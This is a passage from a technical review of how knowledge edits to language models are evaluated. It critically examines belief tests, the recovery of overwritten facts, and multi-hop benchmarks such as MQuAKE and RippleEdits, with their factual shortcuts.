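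The test is called the Self-Assessment Multiple Choice Question. One question is who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. Option A is "Aubert", the unedited model's answer, and option B is "John Russell Hind", the edit target. The model replies with a letter. Another version adds an option C for "uncertain", so that the model doesn't have to pick either answer. Gu and colleagues call it surface compliance when an edited model writes the target in answer to an open-ended question but doesn't choose it from the list.

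They also computed a likelihood margin, which compares the two answers without asking the model to choose:

$$\Delta = \log P'(o^* \mid p) - \log P'(o^c \mid p).$$

The symbols are the same as in the efficacy formula, except that $o^c$ is now the unedited model's answer. A margin of zero means the two answers are equally likely. The results below are for 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the first two columns in percent.

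| Model | Writes the target | Chooses the target | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 14.40 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 8.17 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 2.95 |

The model edited with RLEdit therefore wrote the target but failed to choose it for at least 30.6% of the facts, and the model edited with UltraEdit did so for at least 21.2%. RLEdit's result is more surprising given its margin of 8.17, which means that the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as likely as the old one when the model answered freely.

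AlphaEdit shows no gap in the totals, and Gu and colleagues accept that it really changes the model's memory. That may be too generous, because AlphaEdit was among the methods that usually gave the target after "is not" in Liu and colleagues' negation experiment. A model could choose Hind over Aubert merely because it links "Irene" with "Hind", so passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it.

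### Could something else explain the failures?

A model might fail a multiple-choice test because it favours one letter, follows instructions badly, or was damaged by the edits. Gu and colleagues checked whether the order of the options mattered, but only on the unedited model. In the two-option version, that model chose the target 40.7% of the time when the target came first and 38.4% when it came second. An edit could still make a model favour "A", which is the old answer in their printed template.

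Another of their experiments happens to rule most of this out. They placed short passages before the question, and each passage supported the old answer, the target, a false third answer or nothing relevant. The unedited model wrote the passages for its own old answers, and a larger model wrote the others. These are the percentages of questions on which each model chose the target:

| Model | No passage | For the old answer | For the target | For a third answer | Irrelevant |
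|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 | 17.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 | 69.4 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 | 21.9 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 | 20.0 |

The RLEdit and UltraEdit models chose the target 89% of the time when given a passage supporting it, as often as the unedited model did. They could therefore read the options and reply with the right letter, so their failures without a passage show that the edit did not carry over to a new kind of question.

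It's less clear that those failures reveal a surviving belief. The unedited model chose the target 33.7% of the time, but only 17.6% after reading an irrelevant passage, such as one about a country house in Scotland. A choice that shifts so easily is a poor measure of belief in any model. The model may not have held the old belief firmly either. Gu and colleagues counted an answer as a firm belief if the model repeated it after reading its own passage in support, but that test is easy to pass for models that follow passages so readily. In the Irene example, the model's passage in support of "Aubert" describes 14 Irene, an asteroid, as a radioactive isotope.

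AlphaEdit's result is the most striking. With a passage supporting the old answer, the model's choice of the target fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%. The old fact may have resurfaced, or the edits may have made the model defer more to whatever it reads. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then used 174 unedited facts to measure how strongly the model preferred a passage's answer to the one it remembered. Gentle fine-tuning left the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, unchanged at 62.75%, but it reduced the spread of these preferences across facts by 36%. Random weight changes of the same size reduced the spread by only 2%. When the model had to answer from retrieved documents, some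 of them misleading, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. Gu and colleagues would need to test their passages on unedited facts too before they could attribute AlphaEdit's 5.9% to the old fact.

Anand also found that AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5 to 27.5% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, while edit success stayed at 100%. A multiple-choice test of belief would be uninformative on that model. The AlphaEdit model in the table hasn't degraded that far, since its choices follow the passages. But it has still changed a good deal. The log-probability of its old answers to unrelated questions moved by 6.32 on average, more than with either of the other editors.

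### Editing the same facts again

Facts can change more than once, so Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts in three rounds. The first round inserted the targets, the second replaced them with false answers, and the third put the original targets back. The table shows the percentage of the time that the model chose the answer inserted in the latest round.

| Editor | First round | Second round | Third round |
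|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

No editing method returned to its first-round score. Gu and colleagues conclude that conflicting edits leave residues in the model that make its memory harder to restore. The second-round figures provide little evidence about this, because the inserted answers were false and the unedited model might rarely have chosen them too.

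The third round is better evidence because it has the same targets as the first. But by then the model had been edited 3,000 times instead of 1,000, and general damage from the edits could cause the same drop. With AlphaEdit in particular, the model's scores on standard benchmarks fell as edits accumulated. To separate this damage from the effect of traces of earlier answers, one could insert the targets, make 1,000 edits to unrelated facts, and insert the targets again. If scores fell just as far, the conflict between the answers would not be the cause.

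### Reminding the model of the old answer

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to bring the old answer back by mentioning it before the prompt. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the prompt alone but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. One of their edits changes the creator of Internet Explorer 10 from Microsoft to IBM. To test it, they put the question "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?" before the edit prompt. In other tests, the added text repeats the old answer several times or summarises the Wikipedia article about that answer in up to three sentences.

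The table shows the percentage of the time that the old answer came back after CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. PMET is related to MEMIT. Every method had an efficacy of at least 94.9% under the probability rule.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| ROME (repaired) | 55.0 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
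| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These rates don't measure how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) didn't filter their prompts this way in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits to the same model and counted an edit as successful only if the output contained the new answer and not the old one. Even without the filter, MEMIT's success rate fell from 90.9% on the plain prompt to 46.4% when the prompt followed a sentence that mentioned the old answer.

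The old fact may have little to do with an edited model's return to the old answer when a prompt mentions it. Park and colleagues ran the same prompts on the *unedited* model, which gave the edit's false answer 1.3% of the time on the plain prompt and 40.1% of the time after a sentence that mentioned it. For an edit that turns Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a soccer player, the sentence says that many athletes move from soccer to other sports. It isn't about Jordan, and the model had never learned that he played soccer. Mentioning an answer can therefore raise its rate by 39 points even when the model has no such fact stored, while mentioning the old answer lowers MEMIT's score by about 45 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are close enough to suggest that much of the apparent return to old knowledge is the model repeating a word it has just read.

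Openings that only hint at the old answer lower the success rate less. MEMIT still succeeded 72.7% of the time when the prompt opened with a sentence about something connected to the old answer, such as FIBA, the basketball federation. The failures could again come from association, since no edit changed the link between FIBA and basketball.

### Removing the parts that write the old answer

Xie and colleagues also traced where in the model the old answer comes from. They worked through these steps:

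1. They ran the edited model on the plain prompt and on the same prompt with an opening, and recorded its internal states at every layer.
2. They ran the plain prompt again, but replaced the state of one token at one layer with its counterpart from the run with the opening. At the end of the subject's name, this lowered the new answer's probability when they did it in the early layers. At the end of the prompt, in the later layers, it made the old answer more probable than the new one.
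3. They converted the inputs and outputs of each layer's components into word probabilities, using the matrix that normally produces the model's final output. This technique is known as the logit lens. Some later attention layers sharply raised the old answer's probability.
4. They set the output of those attention layers to zero and repeated the replacement. The old answer no longer overtook the new one.
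5. An attention layer consists of many heads that work in parallel, so they next silenced only the heads whose own output gave the old answer a probability above 10%.

After ROME edits to Llama-3, silencing these heads cut the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The results were similar for MEMIT and for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The old answer was still more probable than the new one in every case, so these heads account for only part of the effect.

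They then took the heads apart. A head's output matrix $W$ can be written as a sum of simple pieces, so that for an input $x$

$$Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top x)\,u_i .$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which the head can write, and the number before it sets the strength. Xie and colleagues removed one direction at a time and ranked the directions by how much each removal lowered the old answer's probability. In one head in layer 27, the top 5% of directions alone put the old answer among the five most likely words in 64% of cases, compared with 5% for the new answer. Removing the top 10% of directions from the chosen heads lowered the old answer's probability in the model's final output from 61.4% to 48.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.1% to 22.7%.

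The removals are good evidence that these heads help produce the old answer. Xie and colleagues go further and claim that the heads and directions contain the original knowledge. But ROME and MEMIT don't change attention weights, so the same directions were there before the edit, and a direction that writes "Microsoft" is presumably useful in any sentence about Microsoft. Attention also carries information from earlier words to later ones, and every opening in the study contains the old answer, so the heads may simply be copying it. Testing the opening "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Apple?" would help to settle this. If the same heads then wrote "Apple" just as strongly, they would be copying from the prompt.

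### Recovering the old answer without mentioning it

Methods that never show the model the answer give better evidence that the old fact survives. *One Mask to Rule Them All* used 3,000 edits to train a mask that deletes between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer, then tested it on 1,700 other edits. The old answer became more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of the test edits, depending on the model and the editing method. The test facts used the same ten relations as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. Still, a single pattern of deletions can hardly hold the answers to 1,700 questions, so they must come from the rest of the model.

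Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, got a similar result without changing the edited model's weights. They trained 16 vectors, placed before the prompt in place of words, to bring back the old answers on 1,000 facts. On 1,000 other facts, the edited model's top word then matched the unedited model's 80% of the time, averaged over three models and five editing methods. With ordinary text tokens instead of trained vectors, the match rate was 49%.

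These recoveries are less surprising given that ROME only adds a matrix to the old weights of one layer. Anything that cancels or avoids the added matrix should bring back much of the old behaviour. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) does this by discarding the strongest components of the edited matrix, using only the edited weights. Baser and colleagues found that their vectors shrink the contribution of a MEMIT edit by 64% to 87%, but the reduction is about as large for facts that don't come back, so something else must matter too. The vectors also raised the share of factual prompts that *unedited* models answered correctly from 35.8% to 55.1%, so they partly work by improving recall in general. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't prove the old knowledge is intact.

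The old answer doesn't always return when an edit is lost. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a model whose answer was edited from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". Later training removed the edit, and the model then answered "London". But for the editors in the recovery experiments, most edits seem to override the old fact rather than replace it.

### Remembering the old fact and still believing it

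Retaining the old fact after an edit need not be a failure, as long as the model treats it as past rather than current. Someone who learns that their country has a new prime minister still remembers the last one, and would be worse informed if they forgot.

*History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models separately on the new fact and the old one. Its test has 8,820 series of facts that replaced one another, such as successive heads of government. After an edit that changes the president of the United States from Obama to Trump, the questions include who held the office from 2017 to 2021 and who held it from 2009 to 2017. GPT-J edited with ROME scored 99.99% on questions about the new period, 2.4% on questions about the old one, and 1.6% on questions about the previous holder that gave no dates.

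So the edited model rarely gives the old fact when asked about the past. MEMIT did no better, scoring 2.2% on historical questions with dates and 1.2% on those without. Yet the vectors of Baser and colleagues recovered 80% of old answers from GPT-J after MEMIT edits on CounterFact, so the old information is apparently still in the weights. However, an unedited GPT-J may also be poor at questions with dates. Yin and colleagues made sure that it could recall the starting fact of each series, which is a slightly different ability. They improved the historical scores by editing in the old fact with its dates alongside the new one, but this makes the historical question another editing target.

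A model that remembers the old fact without believing it should name Obama when asked about 2009 and Trump when asked about the present. It should reject the statement that Obama is the current president. It should also use the new fact in tasks that require it only indirectly, such as addressing a letter to the White House. Mentioning Obama should mislead it no more than mentioning a third politician. A model that still believes the old fact would fail the present-day questions and the letter task. The letter is the most telling test because nothing in the prompt suggests either name.

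Remembering what used to be true hardly justifies giving the old answer after a CounterFact edit. Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, for example, didn't change from French to English at some date. If the edit is true, "French" was always wrong, and the model should at most retain the fact that people used to think so. The edited models in the study by Xie and colleagues were wrong by the edit's standards when they answered "Microsoft", whether they had fallen back on the old fact or copied the name from the prompt. The masks and learned vectors show only that the old answer can be recovered, which is possible even if the model no longer believes it. The multiple-choice test of Gu and colleagues comes closer to measuring belief, because the model has to choose the right answer, but it would be more convincing if irrelevant passages didn't change the result.

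## Multi-hop questions and the shortcuts through them

Besides asking about the edited fact, researchers can ask about something that follows from it. MQuAKE, the dataset most used for this, has an item about Lou Pearlman, the American manager behind the Backstreet Boys. One edit makes him a citizen of India, and another makes Taloga, a small town in Oklahoma, that country's capital. Researchers then ask the model for the capital of the country to which Pearlman belonged. The answer should change from Washington, D.C., to Taloga.

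A model that has only learned to associate "Lou Pearlman" with "India" could answer any rewording of the first edit, but "India" is the wrong answer to this question. No edit prompt mentions both Pearlman and Taloga, so the model can't have memorised a sentence linking the two. Asking about a consequence of the edits therefore looks like a much better test than asking the model to repeat one.

But the item's answer, "Taloga", is itself an edit target, so a model that has merely become prone to say "Taloga" when asked about a capital would pass without connecting Pearlman to India. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) counts 1,852 such items among the 3,000 that most studies use.

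### MQuAKE and its first results

In *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built questions from chains of two to four Wikidata facts, where the object of each fact is the subject of the next. They kept only chains whose facts GPT-J could recall one at a time. ChatGPT then wrote three questions for each chain, naming the first entity and asking for the last.

The counterfactual part, MQuAKE-CF, has 9,218 chains and replaces at least one fact in each, and sometimes all of them, with false ones. The temporal part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 chains, each with one real change between April 2021 and April 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. Most experiments use a subset of 3,000 counterfactual chains, which Zhong and colleagues revised in 2024 to remove edits that contradicted each other.

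A model gets credit if it answers any one of the three questions correctly. With $Q$ for the three questions, $f^*(q)$ for the edited model's answer and $a^*$ for the new answer, the score for one chain is

$$\mathbf{1}\big[\,f^*(q)=a^* \text{ for at least one } q\in Q\,\big].$$

Counting a chain as passed when the model answers any one of its three questions correctly is generous, because a model with an independent 10% chance on each question would pass 27% of the chains. In practice, correct answers are more concentrated in the same chains. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-J edited with ROME answered at least one question correctly for 8.9% of the chains and all three for 4.6%.

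The table shows the original results for GPT-J on the 3,000 chains, in percent, with each chain edited separately. The first column gives the share of chains for which the model recalled each fact in the chain. For the last column, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The unedited model is scored on the old answers.

| Editor | Every fact recalled | Multi-hop | Multi-hop with reasoning |
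|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the editors were "hard coding" the facts instead of integrating them. Even ROME's 7.4% may overstate the effect of its edits. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) scored an unedited GPT-J against the *new* answers and got 7.7%, presumably because many answers are easy guesses, such as "English" or "United States of America". Their prompts may have differed slightly from the original ones, but the unedited model gave the old answers at almost the same rate in both studies. So without written reasoning, ROME's score is about what one would expect from an unedited model.

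The averages also hide a large drop in accuracy on questions with more hops. With written reasoning, the ROME-edited model answered 37.3% of two-hop questions, 10.0% of three-hop questions and 7.7% of four-hop questions. The two-hop figure is close to the 39.5% that the unedited model scored on the old answers to two-hop questions, so a model can sometimes reason from a fact that ROME inserted.

### Six kinds of consequence

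RippleEdits covers more kinds of consequence than chains do. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, illustrate its six tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | What the researchers ask about | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings | They now include Prince |
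| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | They now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | They now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | They now include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Prince's other siblings | Tyka Nelson is still one |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | No change |

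The edits consist of 2,000 recent true facts, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the edit prompt, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model could already produce. A failure therefore can't come from a failed edit or missing underlying facts, though it can still be unclear what follows from a false edit.

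ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Those averages include preservation and relation specificity, two tests that a model can pass by not changing. Every subject aliasing score was at least 86.8%, but an alias like "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the name in the edit prompt. Scores on the other tests varied widely. On logical generalisation, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has many more related facts to update. *ChainEdit* (2025), a later attempt to improve these scores, still calls logical generalisation the most challenging category.

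Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the model's weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion). The models could evidently work out many of the new fact's consequences when the prompt contained it, so poor reasoning explains only part of ROME's failures.

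In samples of 200 ROME failures per model, the model gave its original answer between 20.5% and 27% of the time. In the rest, it gave another wrong answer, wrote unrelated text, or avoided the question with words such as "unknown".

### Going straight from the first entity to the last

A model can answer a multi-hop question without using the intermediate facts. Asked for the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO, it could recall that the CEO is Jack Dorsey (as he was when researchers collected the facts) and that Dorsey is American. Or it could have seen "Twitter" and "United States" together so often in training that it answers without recalling Dorsey. Ju and colleagues call this direct association a factual shortcut.

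In an unedited model, the shortcut does no visible harm because it gives the same answer as reasoning through each hop. After an edit, the two answers can differ. For example, one MQuAKE item changes Dorsey's citizenship to Latvia. A model may answer "Latvia" when asked about Dorsey's citizenship but still answer "United States" when asked about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO. The multi-hop score counts this as a failure, even though the edit worked and the model would have used it if it had gone through Dorsey.

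Shortcuts can also make a failed edit look successful. Suppose an edit changes Lionel Messi's club from Inter Miami to Arsenal, and the test question is which continent his club plays on. The correct answer after the edit is Europe, but a model trained on years of text about Messi at Barcelona might well give that answer even if the edit had done nothing.

Ju and colleagues counted how often the first and last entities of MQuAKE's chains appear in the same paragraph of Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs appear together at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appear together 35,435 times. The country fiddler Jerry Rivers never appears with Donald Trump, the answer to a question about the head of state of Rivers's country.

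To look for shortcuts inside GPT-J, they used knowledge neurons, which are single units in the model's feed-forward layers that strongly affect the answer. The method turns a unit up from zero to its usual activation $\bar w$ in 20 steps and adds up how much the probability $P$ of the right answer responds:

$$\text{attribution} = \frac{\bar w}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial P\big(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar w\big)}{\partial w}.$$

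Units that score above 0.2 count as crucial. If the model answers a multi-hop question by going through the single facts, the question should use many of the units that the single facts use. With $N_{\text{single}}$ and $N_{\text{multi}}$ for the two sets of crucial units, the overlap is

$$O=\frac{|N_{\text{single}}\cap N_{\text{multi}}|}{|N_{\text{single}}|}.$$

The overlap was 3.41% for chains whose ends appear together at most ten times and 2.89% for the others. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the figures were 3.61% and 3.46%. Ju and colleagues conclude that shortcut strength is highly correlated with co-occurrence, and that writing out the reasoning weakens shortcuts. The differences are consistent with both conclusions, but they are all below 0.6 percentage points, and the overlap stays near 3% even where shortcuts should be rare. With a cut-off of 0.1 instead of 0.2, written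 reasoning no longer raised the overlap for the rarer pairs. The paper's correlation of 0.74 is between co-occurrence counts in two text collections, not between co-occurrence and shortcuts.

Their analysis of failures is easier to interpret. They edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2-7B with MEND, ROME and MEMIT, and recorded a shortcut failure when the model got each individual fact in the edited chain right but gave the old final answer. They attribute about 20% of failures to shortcuts, but the percentages in their table are shares of all edited chains. These range from 14.6% to 24.1% and count every chain where the model gave the old answer to at least one of the three questions. It gave the old answer to all three for 9% to 12% of chains, and the ends of those chains appeared together more often on average.

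Ju and colleagues then erased the shortcuts for chains whose ends appear together more than ten times. They found the units crucial for all three multi-hop questions and set those units to zero. The table shows the percentage of chains before and after this change.

| Model and editor | Old answer returns | New answer given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.8 → 25.4 | 29.2 → 29.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8 → 17.5 | 13.7 → 15.8 |
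| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.9 → 22.1 | 12.5 → 14.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MEND | 31.1 → 21.5 | 25.0 → 23.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, ROME | 32.1 → 25.4 | 17.7 → 19.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MEMIT | 29.3 → 22.1 | 17.5 → 20.1 |

On LLaMA-2, erasing the units made the old answer 7 to 10 points less frequent, but the new answer gained at most 2.7 points, and with MEND it became less frequent too. Blocking the direct path mostly didn't make the model use the correct one. It's also uncertain whether the erased units belonged to a direct path. Units that promote "United States" would do so on any path, so erasing them should make that answer less frequent whether or not the model had used Dorsey as an intermediate step.

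### Where the edited fact stands in the chain

An edited model can also give the old answer when there is no shortcut. Zhang, Li and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain. The edited model answers "Hartford" when the question mentions Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

Their explanation starts with how an unedited GPT-J handles such questions. They used the logit lens to read word probabilities from the model's internal states at the last token. Information about the middle entity, here Spain, peaked in layers 15 to 17, and information about the answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the middle entity in the layers between made the answer less likely, while suppressing an unrelated token had no clear effect. The model apparently works out "Spain" first, then retrieves the capital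 from later layers. Locate-then-edit methods change earlier layers, using a prompt that contains the word "Spain", so the later layers still supply "Madrid".

If this is right, accuracy should depend heavily on the position of the edited fact, and it does. After edits with PMET, GPT-J answered 64.3% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. Before editing, the model had scored 50.6% and 41.7% on the original answers, so the second set wasn't much harder.

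The model that answers "Madrid" has gone through Spain as it should, but then used an unedited copy of the fact. Ju and colleagues would count this as a shortcut failure, so their 20% is probably too high. The edit may be fine if the model bypassed Spain, but it was incomplete if the model used an old copy of the fact that the researcher meant to replace. In that case, the edit should count as a failure on the multi-hop question.

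He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested the edited fact's position in the chain together with the layer edited. They used ROME on GPT-J with 240 two-hop questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. They also asked about each hop separately, which shows where a chain fails. When they edited layer 5 and the edited fact came first, the model answered 92.5% of the first hops and 90.8% of the second hops correctly, but only 28.3% of the two-hop questions. So for at least 55% of the chains, it answered both hops correctly but failed to combine them.

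They next tried redundant editing, their term for inserting the same fact into several layers so that a copy would be available wherever the model retrieved it. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows locality on CounterFact.

| Layers edited | Two-hop, edited fact first | Two-hop, edited fact second | Unedited first hop, edited fact second | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
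| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 77.4 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 50.1 | 17.0 |

He and colleagues report that redundant editing nearly doubles average two-hop accuracy, from 16.1% to 31.6%, but somewhat reduces specificity and fluency. All of the gain comes from questions in which the edited fact is second, where the edit target is the final answer. Accuracy fell by five points on questions in which the edited fact is first, where the target is a wrong answer. Six copies of an edit that pushes the model towards its target would produce this pattern even if the model reasoned no better than before. The collapse in locality and the model's worse recall of the unedited first hop are consistent with this explanation.

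Their own measure of overfitting supports this reading. For questions whose first hop is the edited fact, they checked how often the model would have been right if its first-hop answer had been removed from the candidates. For example, after an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, a model asked for that building's country might rank "Eiffel Tower" first and "France" second. The first-hop answer displaced 3.2% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct in the unedited model, 29.8% after an edit to layer 5 and 55.8% after edits to six layers. EVOKE's multi-hop task showed the same pattern with single edits.

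Zhang, Li and colleagues propose a more targeted repair, IFMET, which edits the early layers as usual and then edits later layers using two-hop prompts, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". Without written reasoning, accuracy on the 3,000 MQuAKE chains rose from 11.2% with PMET to 23.0%. The largest gain, from 6.5% to 33.4%, again came when the edited fact was last in the chain. When it was first, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 20.2%. Simply making the model more likely to output the edit's target would not explain that rise, so the method seems to bring some real improvement.

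But IFMET's extra prompts have the same form as the test questions, and in these experiments they came from MQuAKE's own facts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which introduces another multi-hop editor, describes a rival, CaKE, that also builds extra multi-hop prompts for its edits. Multi-hop accuracy was informative in 2023 partly because no editor had been optimised for it. When a method trains on two-hop prompts, a high score is weaker evidence that the model can use the fact in other ways.

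### Passing by looking the fact up

Some systems leave the weights alone and do much better. Zhong and colleagues introduced one of these, MeLLo, along with the dataset. It keeps the edits as sentences in an external list and prompts an unedited model to work through a question in steps:

1. The model writes the next subquestion, such as "What is the country of citizenship of Jared Kushner?"
2. It answers from its own knowledge: the United States.
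3. A search program fetches the stored sentence closest to the subquestion, perhaps "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada".
4. The model judges whether that sentence contradicts its answer. If so, it adopts the stored version.
5. It goes on to the next subquestion or gives the final answer.

With GPT-J and only one chain's edits in the list, MeLLo scored 38.9% on MQuAKE-CF, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT, and 85.9% on MQuAKE-T. Its MQuAKE-CF score fell to 14.2% when the list held the edits for all 3,000 counterfactual chains. With GPT-3.5, the same change lowered MeLLo's score from 52.1% to 30.9%, as the share of chains for which the search found all the relevant edits fell from 88.1% to 59.7%.

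Passing this way shows that the system can split a question, find a sentence and defer to it. That may be enough for someone who only wants correct answers. But it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything, because without the list the model would still answer that Kushner is American. So even when a table lists MeLLo and ROME side by side, their scores don't really measure the same thing.

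The final answer may not even certify the splitting. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *PokeMQA*, proposed hop-wise accuracy, which gives credit only if every intermediate answer the system writes down matches the correct chain. Their own system, also called PokeMQA, hands the comparison with stored edits to a separately trained classifier. These are their results with one chain's edits at a time, in percent:

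| System and model | MQuAKE-CF, final answer | MQuAKE-CF, hop-wise | MQuAKE-T, final answer | MQuAKE-T, hop-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, LLaMA-2-7B | 13.1 | 5.4 | 24.9 | 18.0 |
| MeLLo, LLaMA-2-7B | 33.6 | 9.9 | 97.7 | 0.2 |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 57.4 | 28.8 | 88.1 | 52.8 |
| PokeMQA, LLaMA-2-7B | 44.1 | 30.6 | 75.4 | 60.4 |
| PokeMQA, GPT-3.5 | 67.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 | 68.1 |

MeLLo on LLaMA-2 has the best final-answer score on MQuAKE-T but almost never writes a correct chain. This is possible because each MQuAKE-T chain has one edit, so when chains are tested one at a time, the list of edits that MeLLo searches contains a single sentence, and every search returns it. That sentence often contains the final answer. In an example from Gu, Zhou and colleagues, the question asks for the head of state of the country that the rock band Buckcherry comes from. The model writes a sub-question about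 the band's country and answers the United States. The search returns the sentence naming Joe Biden as the head of state there. The model finds no contradiction, takes "Joe Biden" as its intermediate answer and stops.

The model never asked who the head of state was. Still, hop-wise accuracy is a harsh measure here, because the text contains both facts in the right order and a person could have reached the answer the same way. The score is zero because the model put "Joe Biden" in the slot for the country, so the 0.2% partly measures how well LLaMA-2 follows a template. MeLLo's final-answer score fell from 97.7% to 62.6% when the list held all of MQuAKE-T's edits, which is better evidence that it had been relying on the one-sentence list.

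*Hybrid-DMKG* (2025), which extends multi-hop editing to questions with images, uses hop-wise accuracy as its main score because a correct final answer can come from an incorrect path. *Reason-KE++* (2025) argues that systems that split questions still allow "procedural shortcuts" because their intermediate steps are hard to supervise. Hop-wise accuracy is also limited for weight edits because it relies on written steps. It can't check a model that answers directly, and a model can write a correct chain after reaching its answer some other way.

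### Removing the questions that have shortcuts

The alternative to checking the path is to choose questions for which only one path exists. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, did this for unedited models. Their dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 two-hop questions, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year a given person was born. They applied several filters:

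- They dropped chains whose middle entity is obvious from the first, such as the country of the University of Washington.
- They searched 4.8 billion documents and dropped every chain whose first and last entities appeared in the same one.
- They removed the first entity from each question, so that it asked about the birth year of an unnamed person. If a model still got the answer right, they dropped the question for that model as a guess.
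- They excluded answers in which the model wrote out the middle entity.

They then measured how often a model that answered both single-fact questions correctly also answered the two-hop question. Scores were about a third of those on similar questions without the filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the best of the 41 models tested, scored 8.4% and 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning.

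The low overall figures depend heavily on the mix of questions. Most of the questions involve years, and both models got under 7% right when the middle entity was a year, compared with more than 80% when it was a country. But the filters matter for countries as well. When Yang, Kassner and colleagues checked an older dataset about celebrities, they found that the first and last entities appeared together in a public training corpus for 85% of its questions. This was true of all 468 questions that go from a person to a country to its capital, like the one about Lou Pearlman.

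This changes what we can conclude from the fall from 40.5% to 7.4% on MQuAKE. Shortcuts may account for part of the unedited GPT-J's 40.5%, since the two ends of most MQuAKE chains appear together in Wikipedia. An edited model has no such shortcut to "Taloga", which hardly any text mentions alongside Pearlman. Even a perfect edit would therefore lower the score, to the rate at which GPT-J can combine facts without shortcuts. Nobody has measured that rate on MQuAKE's chains, so it's unclear how much of the fall the editing methods caused. The scores with written reasoning are a fairer test of the edits. On that test, ROME scored about half as high as the unedited model, compared with a fifth as high without written reasoning.

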